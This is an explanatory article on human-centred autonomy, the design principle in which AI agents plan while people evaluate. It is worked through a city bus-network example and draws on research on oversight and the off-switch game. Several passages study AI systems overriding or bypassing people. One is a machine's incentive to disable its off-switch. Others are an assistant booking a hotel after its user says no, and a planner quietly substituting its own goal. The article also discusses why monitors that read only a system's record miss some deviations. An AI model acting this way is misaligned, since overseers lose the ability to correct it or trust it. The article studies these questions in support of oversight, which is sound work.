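# Human-centred autonomy: AI systems that plan while people evaluate

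## The principle and the terms it uses

Human-centred autonomy is a design principle for AI systems that act on someone's behalf. It allows these systems to take over more of the planning, which means working out what to do and in what order. People keep the authority to judge the plans and the results, and they stay accountable for both.

The principle has become a practical matter because of AI agents, systems that pursue goals by acting as well as by answering questions. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026), a philosophical account of how people can control such systems, lists planning multi-step procedures and splitting high-level goals into sub-goals among their newer abilities. For much of the history of automation, engineers left that work to a person. Now that software can do much of it, designers have to decide what the person should still do. They could keep people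 planning, or let machines judge as well as plan. Human-centred autonomy is a middle option in which machines plan and people evaluate.

### Planning, execution and evaluation

Suppose a city asks an AI system to redesign its bus network. The council will pay for the same number of bus-hours next year as this year, but it wants quicker journeys to jobs and to the hospital. The system has the ticket records, the street map and the drivers' contracts. After some hours, it returns a complete proposal with routes, timetables and a schedule for the changeover. It forecasts that the average journey will be six minutes shorter, but under the proposal one hillside estate would have no bus after eight in the evening.

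Planning is working out which actions, in which order, would achieve a goal in a given situation. In the bus case, it covers everything between the council's request and the finished proposal, including which routes to merge, where to use the bus-hours saved, and which depot should switch over first. Passi and Singh (2026) point out in *The Oversight Fallacy* that a user who gives an agent goals also gives it room to decide how to pursue them. Much of the planning therefore passes to the agent along with the goal.

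Execution means carrying out the steps of a plan, such as moving the stops, publishing the timetables and putting drivers on new shifts. The principle does not specify who does this. Software might publish the timetables while a road crew moves the stops.

Evaluation is judging how good a goal, a plan or a result is, by some standard. The council evaluates its goal when it asks whether quicker journeys are the right thing to buy at all. It evaluates the plan when it weighs six minutes for the average rider against the estate's evenings, and it evaluates the result a year later, when it can see who actually takes the bus. The words "by some standard" carry much of the weight here. Measured by average journey time the proposal is excellent, and measured by a rule that no district may lose its evening service it fails outright. More ticket data will not tell the council which of these to apply.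 (Planning contains small judgments of its own, of course, since the system discarded a great many networks on the way to this one, and writers dispute where exactly planning stops and evaluation starts.)

Evaluative authority is the recognised right to set the standard of judgment and to accept, reject or revise plans and results under it. Evaluating a plan does not require this authority. A newspaper columnist can criticise a city's bus plan, and so can a second AI system that the city uses to check the first, but only the city council can send the plan back.

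Accountability means having to explain an outcome and bear its consequences. When a night nurse on the estate can no longer get to her shift, an elected official has to explain why at a public meeting and may lose an election over it. The software can supply an explanation, but it cannot bear the consequences.

The city is the principal, the person or institution that the AI system works for and whose standard counts. The AI system is the planner. The evaluator is whoever judges the plans, here the council's transport committee. A checkpoint is a point where work stops, or where someone may stop it, until the evaluator has formed a judgment.

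These distinctions also appear in what people say they want from AI. In *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026), participants gave separate answers about how much work an AI should do, how closely people should stay involved, how much the AI should lead, and who should have authority over consequential decisions. The results suggest that someone can want to hand over nearly all of the work while keeping the final say. The study records preferences, so it doesn't show whether such an arrangement works.

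### Why "a human in the loop" is a different requirement

"A human in the loop" means that a person has some place in an automated process, without specifying where. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026), a survey of what AI agents can do, rejects treating this as a safeguard that is simply present or absent. People can choose the goal or judge a plan at the start. During the process, they can confirm individual transactions, monitor the activity or intervene. At the end, they can inspect the finished product or investigate the cause of an accident. Each position comes with different information and a different workload. Someone who approves a high-level plan cannot catch a low-level error in it, while someone who sees every action may miss an important one among hundreds.

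Both things could happen in the bus case. A councillor who approves the network map will not notice that the system has a depot's capacity wrong, and a clerk who confirms four hundred timetable uploads in a row may let through the one that leaves the estate without a bus. Both people are in the loop, but only the councillor has evaluative authority, and only if she is free to send the map back.

A loop with a person in it can easily break the principle. Suppose the city's engineers draw twenty candidate networks by hand, and an AI system scores them and adopts the winner. The principle rules out this arrangement because the AI system makes the judgment that decides what the city gets, even though people do nearly all of the work.

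Conversely, a person can hold evaluative authority without being part of the process at all. Specialists often distinguish a human in the loop, whose decision the process waits for, from a human on the loop, who supervises a process that runs by itself. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026) describes three ways of overseeing an AI system. In synchronous oversight, people watch operations in real time and can intervene at once. In asynchronous oversight, they review logs or audits periodically. In anticipatory oversight, they shape which actions are permitted, either beforehand or between cycles of operation. A council that rules, before any planning starts, that every district keeps an evening bus is exercising anticipatory oversight. It has set part of the standard within which the system then plans. But setting a standard is only part of evaluative authority as defined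 above, and a council that never afterwards looked at a plan or a result would have given up the rest of that authority.

The principle requires that people be able to judge the plan and its results, not that they approve every action. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) treats approving every action as impossible once agents carry out long and complex chains of actions. It calls instead for structured human decisions at defined intervention points, matched to how risky, reversible and sensitive the action is.

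A person's presence in a decision process is a poor sign that they control it. The European Data Protection Supervisor, or EDPS (2025), warned that adding a human to the process does not ensure better outcomes, and that an organisation should not use the human to deflect accountability for what the system decides. Zhu (2025), in *Innovation in Automated and AI-Driven Decision Making*, wrote that people disagree about what "decision-making" means partly because, when an AI recommends and a human approves, it is unclear who is really in control.

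### Where the principle comes from

The principle seems to have no single founding text. It comes from several traditions, mainly control engineering, aviation safety and the more recent field of human-centred AI, some of which contribute one half of the principle but conflict with the other.

In control engineering, planning was the human's job. Thomas Sheridan, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, studied supervisory control, in which a person directs equipment through a computer instead of handling it directly. *Interaction of Human Cognitive Models and Computer-based Models in Supervisory Control* (Sheridan, 1984) describes two layers of computer between the person and the equipment. The lower layer runs the machinery, and the upper layer helps the supervisor with six tasks: planning, teaching the lower layer what to do, monitoring it, discovering when it has failed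 or finished, intervening in emergencies, and learning from experience. Planning also comes first in a later list from the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society (HFES), which has "programming" in place of teaching and "diagnosing" in place of discovering failures.

Human-centred autonomy partly reverses that allocation. The machine moves from carrying out instructions to drawing them up, so planning, the first item on Sheridan's list, is no longer the human's job. Evaluation remains with the human. Sheridan also made the supervisor responsible for determining which of the system's possible states is wanted, which is evaluation by the definitions above, and he was running experiments on how people balance several objectives at once. Planning had already begun to shift in 1984, when his group was working on computer graphics for humans and computers to plan trajectories together.

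The word "human-centred" and the insistence on command come from aviation. Billings (1991), in *Human-Centered Aircraft Automation*, a NASA report for cockpit designers, airlines and pilots, responded to accidents that grew out of the interaction between crews and their automatic systems. He defined human-centred automation as automation "designed to work cooperatively with human operators in the pursuit of stated objectives". He reasoned that the pilot bears the ultimate responsibility for the safety of the flight and must therefore be in command. To command, the pilot must be involved, which requires being informed. The pilot must also be able to monitor the automation, so the automation must be predictable. On this account, a fully autonomous machine is by definition not human-centred, because the human has no critical role in it once the design is finished.

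Billings also distinguished two ways of managing automation, and the distinction applies to AI agents almost unchanged. Under management by consent, the automation works by itself once it has been given goals, but needs the manager's agreement before each new phase. The Airbus A320, for example, would not begin a programmed descent from cruising altitude until the pilot enabled it. Under management by exception, the automation does everything the mission requires unless the pilot objects. In the bus changeover, the city would be managing by consent if it had to approve each stage, and by exception if the work continued until a councillor objected. Billings found management by consent more attractive, provided the consent was informed, and he wanted more research on how to keep it from becoming perfunctory.

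Billings would have had reservations about leaving planning to AI systems. He worried that pilots with little to do would lose their grip on the flight, and one remedy he proposed was to design the higher levels of automation so that they still required planning and decisions from the crew. He also relayed an airline's suggestion that long-haul pilots should have tools for replanning the flight for economy while under way. The principle therefore hands over a task that he wanted people to keep so that they would stay fit to command. His views firmly support the principle only on authority. Dekker, in *Human-centred automation for ATM* (air traffic management), recalls him arguing that nobody can hold a controller responsible for something over which the controller lacks full authority. This argument links authority and responsibility, both of which the principle reserves for people.

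The word "accountable" in the 1991 report can mislead readers. Billings required the automation itself to be accountable, meaning that the pilot could ask it to justify what it had done. This requirement does not make the machine bear any consequences, and Billings left responsibility for the outcome with the human operators.

Raja Parasuraman, Sheridan and Christopher Wickens offered a finer division of the work in 2000. The reference page *Human Supervisory Control of Automation* lists the four classes of function in their model: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision and an action, and implementing the action. Designers can automate each class to a different degree. For the buses, the classes would be collecting ticket records, forecasting demand, settling on a network and changing the service. Human-centred autonomy is peculiar in that the boundary between planner and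 evaluator falls inside the third class, where the system drafts a network and the council accepts or rejects it. The model has no separate class for judging whether the goal was worth having or how the result turned out.

Many older scales of automation ran along a single line, from a person doing everything to a computer doing everything, so more automation meant less human control. Ben Shneiderman, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, argued in 2020 that automation and human control are independent dimensions and that a good design can score high on both. In a phone camera, for example, software sets the focus and exposure, while the photographer still decides what to photograph and when. The principle depends on Shneiderman's claim. If every gain in automation meant an equal loss of human control, a city that let software plan its whole network would have given up control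 of the network. But independence only makes it possible to combine high automation with high human control. Somebody still has to build the controls that let a committee change the standard and get a different plan.

Serafini, Barbosa and colleagues (2021), in *On some foundational aspects of human centered Artificial Intelligence*, say that a human-centred agent must have explicit goals, never be fully autonomous, and always allow people to intervene. They conclude that the agent must be able to observe signals that a person wishes to interrupt an action, including one that is only planned. *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI* (2026) likewise requires that people be able to veto decisions based on AI. Bryson and Theodorou (2019), in *How Society Can Maintain Human-Centric Artificial Intelligence*, argue that society keeps AI human-centric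 by maintaining ordinary levels of human accountability for the devices it produces. A related requirement, meaningful human control, is that a system respond to human reasons and that its conduct be traceable to a person who understands it. None of these requirements depends on whether the human or the machine does the planning.

### Which levels of autonomy fit

A more recent framework does address planning directly. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines an agent's autonomy as the extent to which its designers intend it to operate without involving its user. The paper treats autonomy as a design choice separate from capability, so a very capable agent that must consult its user before every action has low autonomy. It distinguishes five levels by the user's remaining role and illustrates each with the same agent and the same request, for a report on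 the economic impact of generative AI in the United States.

| Level and role of the user | Who plans | What the user can do | Fit with the principle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, operator | The user | Runs the work and calls on the agent for help | People keep authority, but no planning moves to the AI |
| 2, collaborator | Both | Edits the agent's draft plan, takes over tasks at any time | Fits, with the planning shared |
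| 3, consultant | The agent | Reviews the plan, requests changes, pauses the work | Fits best |
| 4, approver | The agent | Sees the plan, resolves blockers, signs off on consequential actions | Fits only in part |
| 5, observer | The agent | Reads the activity log, can shut the agent off | Does not fit |

At level 3 the user is a consultant, whose role is almost purely to evaluate. The agent drafts a plan, the user says what is wrong with it, and the agent revises it. The user may be unable to edit the output or take over the work. In the bus example, the committee replies that the estate must keep its evening service, and the system produces a new network that takes the bus-hours from somewhere else.

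At level 4 the agent displays its plan only for transparency and does not ask for an opinion on it. The user can list in advance which actions need approval. If the committee has listed the closing of a stop, it will receive thirty-one requests to close a stop, each reasonable on its face, but no one will ask it whether six minutes are worth the estate's evenings. The committee can decide on parts of the plan but has no authority over the plan as a whole. A better list would help, but Feng and colleagues concede that it may be hard for an agent to determine reliably which actions are consequential. At level 5, an off-switch lets the council stop the changeover but not get a different one, and the right to revise is part of evaluative authority.

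These levels are an imperfect guide to the principle, for two reasons. In this framework a "user" may be another AI agent, so two pieces of software could fully fit level 3 with no person judging anything. Level numbers also mean different things on different scales. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), which compares several scales, includes one in which the AI becomes a co-equal collaborator at level 3, whereas Feng and colleagues place collaboration at level 2.

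*Separating Capability from Permission* (2026) has a scale for organisations in which the permitted level depends on how much accountability the organisation is prepared to accept. At level A4, people specify goals, success criteria and guardrails in advance and do not approve individual actions. This is closer to the principle than the approver's role is, as long as someone then judges the results against the success criteria. At A5, people only set policies and operational authority passes to the agents, which goes further than the principle allows.

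### Operative and evaluative agency

The closest published statement of the principle is by Zhu, Lu and Ding in the journal *AI and Ethics* (2026). They argue that human oversight can go wrong in two ways. Designers may constrain an AI agent so tightly that it becomes mere automation, or they may reduce the human to a rubber stamp. Their answer is to treat agency as layered. The AI has operative agency, which it uses to carry out the task, while people have evaluative agency, which they exercise through verification, steering and substitution. In the bus case, verification would be checking that the proposal stays within the budget and that its journey times are accurate. Steering would be telling the system to protect evening services. Substitution would be replacing the new routes in one district with the old ones.

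In the framework, "task execution" covers more than execution as defined above. A commentary on a 2025 preprint of the framework, *AI human oversight*, defines operative agency as the capacity to generate solutions, which includes planning. The commentary's example is a medical system that produces a diagnosis. The doctor checks whether a responsible expert would accept the reasoning, without repeating the diagnostic work. She then weighs things the diagnosis leaves out, such as whether this patient wants to go through a year of painful treatment. Goals are divided in the same way, with the AI handling sub-goals and people holding authority over the high-level objectives.

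Zhu and his co-authors also argue that the evaluator needs only an explanation that agrees with criteria people have set outside the system and with what human experts understand. They call this property external reasoning faithfulness, and they think such an explanation is often better than an account of the model's internal workings. For the transport committee, this would mean an argument about riders, bus-hours and districts that a transport planner could contest line by line.

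Business writers divide the work in much the same way without using any theory of agency. *The Integrator Advantage* (2026), on AI agents in small and medium-sized companies, allows agents to execute tasks and assigns goal-setting, value judgement, approval and liability to human roles. An agent may prepare the validation of an invoice, but the finance department is responsible for the booking and the payment.

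Evaluative agency differs from evaluative authority. In the framework of Zhu and colleagues, agency is something people exercise, and it requires competence, time and usable information. Authority is a right that a city charter can grant immediately. A transport committee may therefore have the right to reject the bus plan without knowing whether it should. Substitution is the hardest test of agency, because a committee that wants to replace part of the network needs an alternative, which someone also has to plan.

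## The arguments for leaving evaluation with people

A transport committee with the right to reject a bus plan may be far worse than the planning software at predicting who will ride which bus, so the city needs a reason to leave the judgment with the committee. The most familiar reason is responsibility, since somebody has to answer for the outcome and software can't. Another is that checking a plan is often easier than making one. Four other arguments rely on neither idea and start instead from authority, missing information, uncertainty about what people want, and the value of deciding for oneself. They differ a good deal in how much they prove.

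### Authority over purposes

Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Ineliminable Anchor*, argue that AI systems serving human purposes will always need human judgment somewhere, even if software takes over the routine checking. They separate two activities that can look alike. Clarifying what the principal already intends is a matter of information, and a machine may be good at it. Establishing or revising a goal takes a standing that institutions confer under their own rules. In steps, the argument runs:

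1. An AI system that serves people works towards a goal that some person or institution had the standing to set.
2. Changing that goal takes the same standing.
3. Skill at planning, or at predicting what the principal will want, does not confer it.
4. The system therefore may not revise the goal on its own, however capable it becomes.

Halfway through its work, the bus-planning system might conclude that the same bus-hours would do more good if the council aimed at school attendance instead of journeys to jobs. It may be right, and it can put the finding in its report. Li and colleagues see a place for AI analysis and advice when people set policy goals or research agendas. But the system must not plan for school attendance and present the result as an answer to the council's request. A human consultant who did that would also be overstepping, even if attendance rose.

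The argument does not depend on machines being unintelligent, so better AI does not weaken it. However, Li and colleagues write only about systems that serve human purposes. Someone who thinks an AI system should produce the best outcome, regardless of who authorised it, will reject that starting point.

A more practical objection concerns whose purposes the system serves and what happens if those purposes are bad. If the hillside estate voted against the council's majority, and the majority told the system to plan as if the estate did not exist, the argument from authority would make that instruction the standard. Li and colleagues distinguish the principal from the beneficiaries, whose interests the system should serve, and in this case the principal's instruction conflicts with the interests of some beneficiaries. They also note that a person's instructions, intentions, preferences, interests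 and values are different targets for a system to follow. They adopt the standard that the principal sets, but concede that its legitimacy lies outside their framework and that society has to judge it.

One can reply that a principal's bad purpose does not give the machine the principal's authority. A court can strike down an unlawful instruction, and voters can remove a council that gives a spiteful one, so people still do the correcting. A planner that secretly corrected the council would be applying its own standard, which nobody had authorised. The argument also allows the system to refuse. If it declines to plan a network that ignores the estate, the council keeps its purpose and must defend it in public, whereas quietly planning a fairer network would replace that purpose.

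The strength of this reply depends on the quality of the courts and elections behind it. If the principal is a dictatorship, or a company whose victims have no say, the argument still shows that the machine has no right to choose the purpose, but not that the principal does.

The argument also has a gap when the city is well run. If standing comes from rules, the council could pass a rule that lets the software choose the city's transport goals. Li and colleagues accept that people may delegate the application of a standard, as long as the authority behind it can still be traced to people or institutions. That condition rules out a system that takes the council's authority, but a council tempted to give its authority away needs another reason to keep it, such as knowledge that its members have and the system lacks.

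### Information that the record lacks

Li and colleagues offer a small theorem about such missing knowledge, which they call Proposition 1. It concerns a system's internal record, meaning every input, state, output and log that the system can read. A monitor reads this record and gives a verdict on whether the system kept to its authorised goal. The reasoning is short:

1. In some tasks, two runs can leave exactly the same record although one kept to the goal and the other did not.
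2. A monitor that reads only the record gives both runs the same verdict.
3. One of those verdicts is wrong, so no such monitor can be right about every run.
4. Telling the two runs apart takes information from outside the record.

The two runs leave identical records, so the monitor gives them the same verdict. Since the correct verdicts differ, the monitor must be wrong about one of the runs. This is true whatever the monitor's size, design or training. Adding more monitors that read the same record does not help, because each receives the same evidence about both runs.

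One formal example is a software agent told to update a particular service, which it can reach only through an alias, a label that the network translates into a real address. The alias leads to the right service in one environment and to a different service in another, but the agent sends the same commands and receives the same responses in both. A bus planner could have the same problem with a hospital that exists in its record only as an address. If the outpatient clinic moved across town last month and nobody updated the map, the finished plan will look the same as if the clinic had stayed put, and the buses meant to serve it will run on schedule to the old address.

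Fabricated citations are a more familiar case. A bibliography entry with authors, title, journal and year looks the same whether or not the paper exists. Readers can't tell from the citing paper alone, but they can find out by searching the literature. Li and colleagues cite an audit of biomedical papers from early 2026, in which roughly one paper in every 277 contained an invented reference. They also mention a report by the consultancy Deloitte, published by the Australian government, that contained an invented quotation from a federal court judgment. The fabrication became public only after a university researcher alerted the media.

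The proposition rules out a monitor that never errs in either direction, but a monitor that is right nearly all the time may still be very useful. The proposition also applies only to tasks where the matching pair of runs is possible. When a program checks a formal proof against a stated theorem, the record contains everything the verdict depends on, so the proposition does not apply.

It also does not show that a person must supply the missing information. A literature search is a database query, which software can run. A live feed from the hospital's register would show the bus planner that the clinic had moved. Li and colleagues agree that sensors, data and automatic verifiers can carry a principal's standard into a system, and that software can do the checking once people have validated it. They state that added information is enough exactly when any two runs with the same record and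 the same added information also have the same correct verdict. Information can meet this condition whether or not a person supplies it.

A person who reads only the record is no better placed than the software. If the transport committee sees only the planner's own report, it will approve the routes to the old clinic. The proposition therefore implies that the city's evaluators, whether councillors or programs, need information from outside the record.

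The same paper contains a second impossibility result, that no algorithm can correctly predict for every system, from its description, whether the system will keep its goal forever. To prove this, Li and colleagues imagine a system that simulates another program step by step and switches to a new goal if that program ever halts. Predicting whether the system keeps its goal then requires predicting whether the program halts, and Alan Turing showed in the 1930s that no algorithm can do this for every program. The result is a good reason to keep checking a system while it runs. Like the first result, though, it gives no reason to think that a councillor can do what an algorithm cannot, and Li and colleagues say that any such human ability would need a separate argument.

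Still, when the missing information is what people want, they are an unusual source for it. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) takes it as a principle that human behaviour is the ultimate source of information about human preferences. No register records how many minutes the council would add to the average journey to keep the estate's evening bus. If the councillors have never thought about it, there may be no fact to record until they decide.

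But behaviour covers much more than formal judgments. A system could study ten years of the council's budgets, votes and correspondence and estimate well what the council would choose. Game theory can make precise the question of whether such a system should still ask.

### Deferring when the goal is uncertain

A system that pursues a fixed goal has an incentive to stop people switching it off, because it achieves nothing once it is off. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2017), in *The Off-Switch Game*, asked what would reverse that incentive. In their model, a machine has a plan and three possible moves. It can act at once and bypass the human. It can propose the plan and wait, after which the human either lets it proceed or switches it off. Or it can switch itself off, which is worth zero. The argument they derive has these steps:

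1. The machine's aim is whatever is good for the human.
2. The machine is uncertain whether its plan is good for the human.
3. The human can tell, and stops the plan only if it is bad.
4. Proposing the plan and waiting therefore has a higher expected value than acting at once or doing nothing.

Suppose a new bus network would be worth +10 to the city with probability 0.6 and −20 with probability 0.4. These probabilities reflect the AI planner's uncertainty about how much the council values evening service to the estate. Acting at once has an expected value of 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−20) = −2, and doing nothing has a value of 0. If the planner defers to a person who judges plans perfectly, that person approves a good plan and rejects a bad one, so the expected value is 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6.

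In general, suppose the plan is worth U to the human and stopping it is worth 0. A human who judges perfectly picks the better option in each case, so deferring to them yields the expected value of the larger of U and 0. Without the human, the machine must make one choice for all cases, so the best it can get is the larger of E[U] and 0. This is never more than deferring yields, and it is strictly less whenever the plan has some chance of being good and some chance of being bad. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that this holds even if the machine is highly confident in its plan. They compare it to the standard theorem in decision theory that free information never has negative expected value.

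The argument for deferring depends on the human's choice tracking the plan's real worth. If the human presses the switch at random, the machine has no reason to wait. Real evaluators fall somewhere between random and perfect. Let e be the probability that the committee gets it wrong, either by rejecting a good plan or by approving a bad one. Deferring is then worth 0.6 × (1 − e) × 10 + 0.4 × e × (−20), which simplifies to 6 − 14e. With a committee that errs one time in ten, deferring is still worth 4.6 to the city. An unsure planner should therefore consult even a rather poor judge, until e reaches about 0.43, where deferring is worth no more than doing nothing.

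If the planner improves so that its plans are good with probability 0.9 and bad with probability 0.1, acting at once is worth 9 − 2 = 7 and deferring is worth 9 − 11e. Deferring is then better only if e is below 2/11, or about 0.18. The third row of the table shows the result if the planner improves again.

| Chance that the plan is good | Value of acting at once | Value of deferring | Deferring is best if e is below |
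|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | −2 | 6 − 14e | 0.43 |
| 0.9 | 7 | 9 − 11e | 0.18 |
| 0.99 | 9.7 | 9.9 − 10.1e | 0.02 |

So the more reliable the planner is, the more accurate the human judge must be for deferring to be the best choice. This is awkward for human-centred autonomy because planning software improves much faster than transport committees do. Higher stakes partly offset the effect. If a bad plan in the last row cost the city 200 instead of 20, deferring would be best as long as the judge's error rate was no more than about 0.17.

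Hadfield-Menell and colleagues recognised the problem and gave the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. The car should not offer the child an off-switch, because it has good information about what it is supposed to do and the toddler is a very poor judge of whether it is doing it. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) likewise describes a robot as having less incentive to leave the switch alone if it has too little uncertainty about what the human wants and the human is known to be irrational.

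*Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) shows how little human error it takes for an AI to do better by acting without asking. In its example, an AI assistant is deciding whether to book an expensive hotel for its user. The hotel's value to her is equally likely to be anything from −10 to 90, so the assistant is 90% sure that she would like it. Booking without asking has an expected value of 40, and asking has an expected value of 40.5 if her answers are always accurate. If her answers mislead the assistant more than about 1.2% of the time, booking without asking has the higher expected value. Such an error rate is plausible, because people mishear, deceive themselves and sometimes lie for strategic reasons.

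Neth also distinguishes an assistant that defers, which does what the user says, from one that only listens, which hears her answer and then makes its own choice. If her answers mislead it 2% of the time, an assistant that listens will book the hotel even after she says no, because booking still has a positive expected value. A council that checks only whether its planner consults the committee could miss this kind of disobedience.

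Perhaps the machine is right to go ahead in such cases, as the toddler's car is. Neth grants that overriding an unreliable judge looks sensible if the machine began with reasonable beliefs about what people want. But designers turned to deference because they could not write down the right goal, and writing down the right initial beliefs is presumably just as hard. A machine with mistaken beliefs can be confidently wrong and therefore fail to ask. Neth applies this to an example from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, in which a plan to stop climate change would permanently turn the sky orange. If the machine were sure enough that people would accept this, and doubted their answers enough, it would carry out the plan without asking.

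Even a perfectly rational judge may lack facts that the planner has. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which an AI assistant has written code to delete some files. Only the assistant knows whether the code suits an old or a new operating system, and only the human knows which system the computer runs. A mismatch can cause a minor failure or a crash. If the assistant always waits for permission, the pair's best expected payoff is 1. If it runs old-style code at once and asks only about new-style code, which might crash the computer, the expected payoff rises to 1.75. The human can then infer from the request which kind of code the assistant has.

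Garber and colleagues prove a more general result. If the human has no relevant information beyond what the AI has, there is an optimal arrangement in which the AI never defers, and if the AI has nothing to add to what the human knows, there is one in which it always defers. In this model, the bus committee's approval improves the outcome only if its members know something the planner doesn't, most likely what the estate means to the city. Giving the human more information does not always make the AI defer more. In one variant of the file example, the assistant asks less often when the human learns the exact version of the operating system.

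The incentive to defer can also shrink as the machine learns. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that in their model the human's decision about the off switch is the only source of information about the goal. A machine with other sources might disable the switch, learn what it needs from them, and then decide for itself. A bus planner that has read ten years of council minutes may have little left to learn from the committee. Keeping the machine artificially unsure is a poor remedy, because it plans badly when it underrates its own knowledge.

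Designers could instead make deference independent of the machine's uncertainty. *The Oversight Game* (2025) describes a framework by Nayebi that meets formal criteria for keeping an AI system open to correction. The framework uses strictly ranked priorities and does not require the system to be uncertain about human preferences. If accepting correction ranks above completing the task, no gain on the task can justify bypassing the committee. The designers must then justify that ranking themselves, and the off-switch game supports it best when mistakes are serious and the evaluators know something the machine does not.

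### The worth of deciding for oneself

The last two arguments treat human judgment as a means to better plans, so both weaken as machines get better at predicting what people would choose. A fourth argument does not have this weakness:

1. Deciding about one's own life, or taking part in decisions about one's own city, has a value to people beyond the quality of the result.
2. People lose this value if a machine does the judging for them.
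3. A somewhat better result does not always make up for the loss.
4. People therefore have a reason to keep some judgments even where a machine would judge as well.

Whether people value deciding in this way is partly an empirical question. *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* surveyed 289 adults in the United States who had used AI before, between April and July 2026. The researchers wrote 45 scenarios, five in each of nine areas of life, ranging from booking travel to support in emotional distress. Each participant saw one randomly chosen scenario from every area, which produced 2,601 sets of ratings. The main question was how much of the task participants would want an AI system to do if it could do all of it, from 0 (none) to 4 (the entire task).

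Participants mostly wanted to hand over a good deal, but seldom everything. They chose "a lot" in 25.8% of cases, the entire amount in 15.0% and none in 16.0%. The averages were highest for travel (2.40) and communication (2.37) and lowest for mental health and emotional support (1.51), where nearly a third of the answers were "none". On average, people trusted an AI agent working alone less than they trusted a human worker, and they trusted a human-AI team about as much as the human.

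The researchers then tested what predicted these preferences, accounting for each person having answered nine times. Trust in the AI was the strongest predictor, with each extra point of trust on a five-point scale associated with wanting 0.47 of a point more automation. People who had used AI for the same task also tended to want more, as did people who expected to save money. People who worried that automation would make life less exciting or fulfilling wanted less of it, by 0.08 of a point for each point of worry. That association is statistically significant but small, about a sixth the size of the one for trust.

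People also described in their own words how they would like the AI to work. Of 2,156 usable answers, 66.2% included a request for help or collaboration, 48.0% included a request for the AI to do the task itself, and about a quarter included both. One participant wanted an agent to find suitable appointment times but to "ask for my approval before confirming any appointment". The researchers call this pattern bounded autonomy, which closely resembles the division of work in human-centred autonomy. But only 8.8% of the answers explicitly mentioned keeping a right to review, approve, override or make the final decision.

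That figure is hard to interpret. The question was about how the AI should do the task, so people who didn't mention approval may have taken it for granted. The researchers also asked only people who wanted at least some automation, which excluded those most likely to insist on deciding for themselves. More than half of the participants used language models at least once a day, and all of them were judging imaginary agents, so they had never experienced those agents failing.

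A sceptic could object that the survey measures preferences, and that a preference for deciding is no better a justification than a preference for being driven to work. Many people find decisions tiring and would happily make fewer of them. The argument can accommodate this, because people who choose to leave a decision to a machine, and can take it back, are still choosing for themselves. It therefore doesn't give anyone a duty to evaluate. For the bus network, it gives residents a claim to be heard, but it doesn't give the transport committee a reason to read every timetable.

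A more serious mismatch between this evidence and human-centred autonomy is that the survey covered fulfilment from an activity as a whole, which may come from planning it as much as from judging the result. Someone who loves working out the route of a long walking holiday loses that pleasure when software produces the route and asks for approval. If fulfilment is what matters, some people should keep the planning and let the machine check their plans. The argument supports leaving people whichever part of a task they care about, which will only sometimes be the evaluation.

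### Risk and the cost of waiting

People might want to keep a decision for safety reasons even if they would otherwise happily give it up. In *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) at the AI company Hugging Face claim that risks to people increase as users cede more control to an AI agent. They collected writing about such agents from researchers, vendors, industry surveys and journalists, sorted the claimed benefits and harms under fourteen values, and considered how each one changes over five levels of autonomy. The levels range from an AI model whose output has no effect on what the program does next to one that writes and runs new code of its own.

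Mitchell and colleagues argue that risks to safety, security and privacy all grow with each level of autonomy. One reason is that people can set guardrails only around behaviour they have foreseen, while a more autonomous agent can start more processes outside those limits. Errors also accumulate, because a wrong step early in a long task affects later ones. Mitchell and colleagues draw a parallel with 1980, when computer systems wrongly indicated that more than 2,000 Soviet missiles were heading for North America. Bomber crews rushed to their stations before people compared the different warning systems and found that the alarm was false.

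Mitchell and colleagues organise judgments about plausible harms. They did not measure how often agents at each level cause damage, so the claim that risk rises with autonomy is a well-argued expectation. Their levels also track how much of the program the model controls rather than how much of the planning it does. A system that designs an entire bus network and then waits for the council to decide could be doing very demanding planning with little power to act. The paper therefore supports keeping people able to reject plans, but it gives less reason to stop software from making them.

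The usual reply is that slower systems forgo benefits. If the city has 50,000 bus journeys a day and the new network would save six minutes on each, riders lose 5,000 hours for every day of delay. Waiting a month for a committee to meet and vote can lose them 150,000 hours. Mitchell and colleagues themselves list efficiency and assistance among the benefits that may grow with autonomy. In simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, strengthening a machine's incentive to accept oversight reduced the value it produced once the incentive passed a certain point. The loss was steeper when the machine had more options, and planning a city-wide bus network involves a great many.

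Mitchell and colleagues answer part of this by pointing out that tracing and repairing a chain of errors also takes time, so an inaccurate agent may save less time than it seems to. Their response to the claim that powerful AI could make up for human error and irrationality is less convincing. They say people should always keep some level of control, but this restates their position without showing that human errors would do less harm than the machine's.

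Whether human evaluation is worth the delay depends on the decision. Where decisions are frequent and mistakes are easy to undo, waiting for an evaluator holds up a lot of work and adds little. The delay matters less than the harm it may prevent when a mistake would be large or permanent. The city could sensibly wait a month before selling a depot, but it would have little reason to wait that long before moving a single stop.

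## Where planning ends and evaluation begins

Every argument for leaving evaluation with people assumes that a designer can tell evaluation from planning. In the bus case this looks easy, because the council says what it wants and the software works out how to provide it. An old view in philosophy supports that division, and later philosophers have found several faults in it.

### Ends for people, means for machines

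Aristotle wrote in the *Nicomachean Ethics* that "we deliberate not about ends but about means." In his example, a doctor takes healing for granted as the end and looks for a way to achieve it. David Hume went further and denied that reason could choose ends at all. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Practical Reason* quotes his claim that reason "is, and ought only to be the slave of the passions". On this view, reasoning can show that a bus route misses the hospital, but not that anyone should care whether patients get there.

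The political scientist Herbert Simon turned the idea into a theory of organisations in *Administrative Behavior* (1947). He held that every decision rests on factual premises, such as "the new route will carry 900 passengers a day", and value premises, such as "evening service matters more than speed". Evidence can confirm or refute only the factual ones. Simon used the distinction to divide the work between legislatures and officials, though he accepted that in practice officials also make many of the value judgments.

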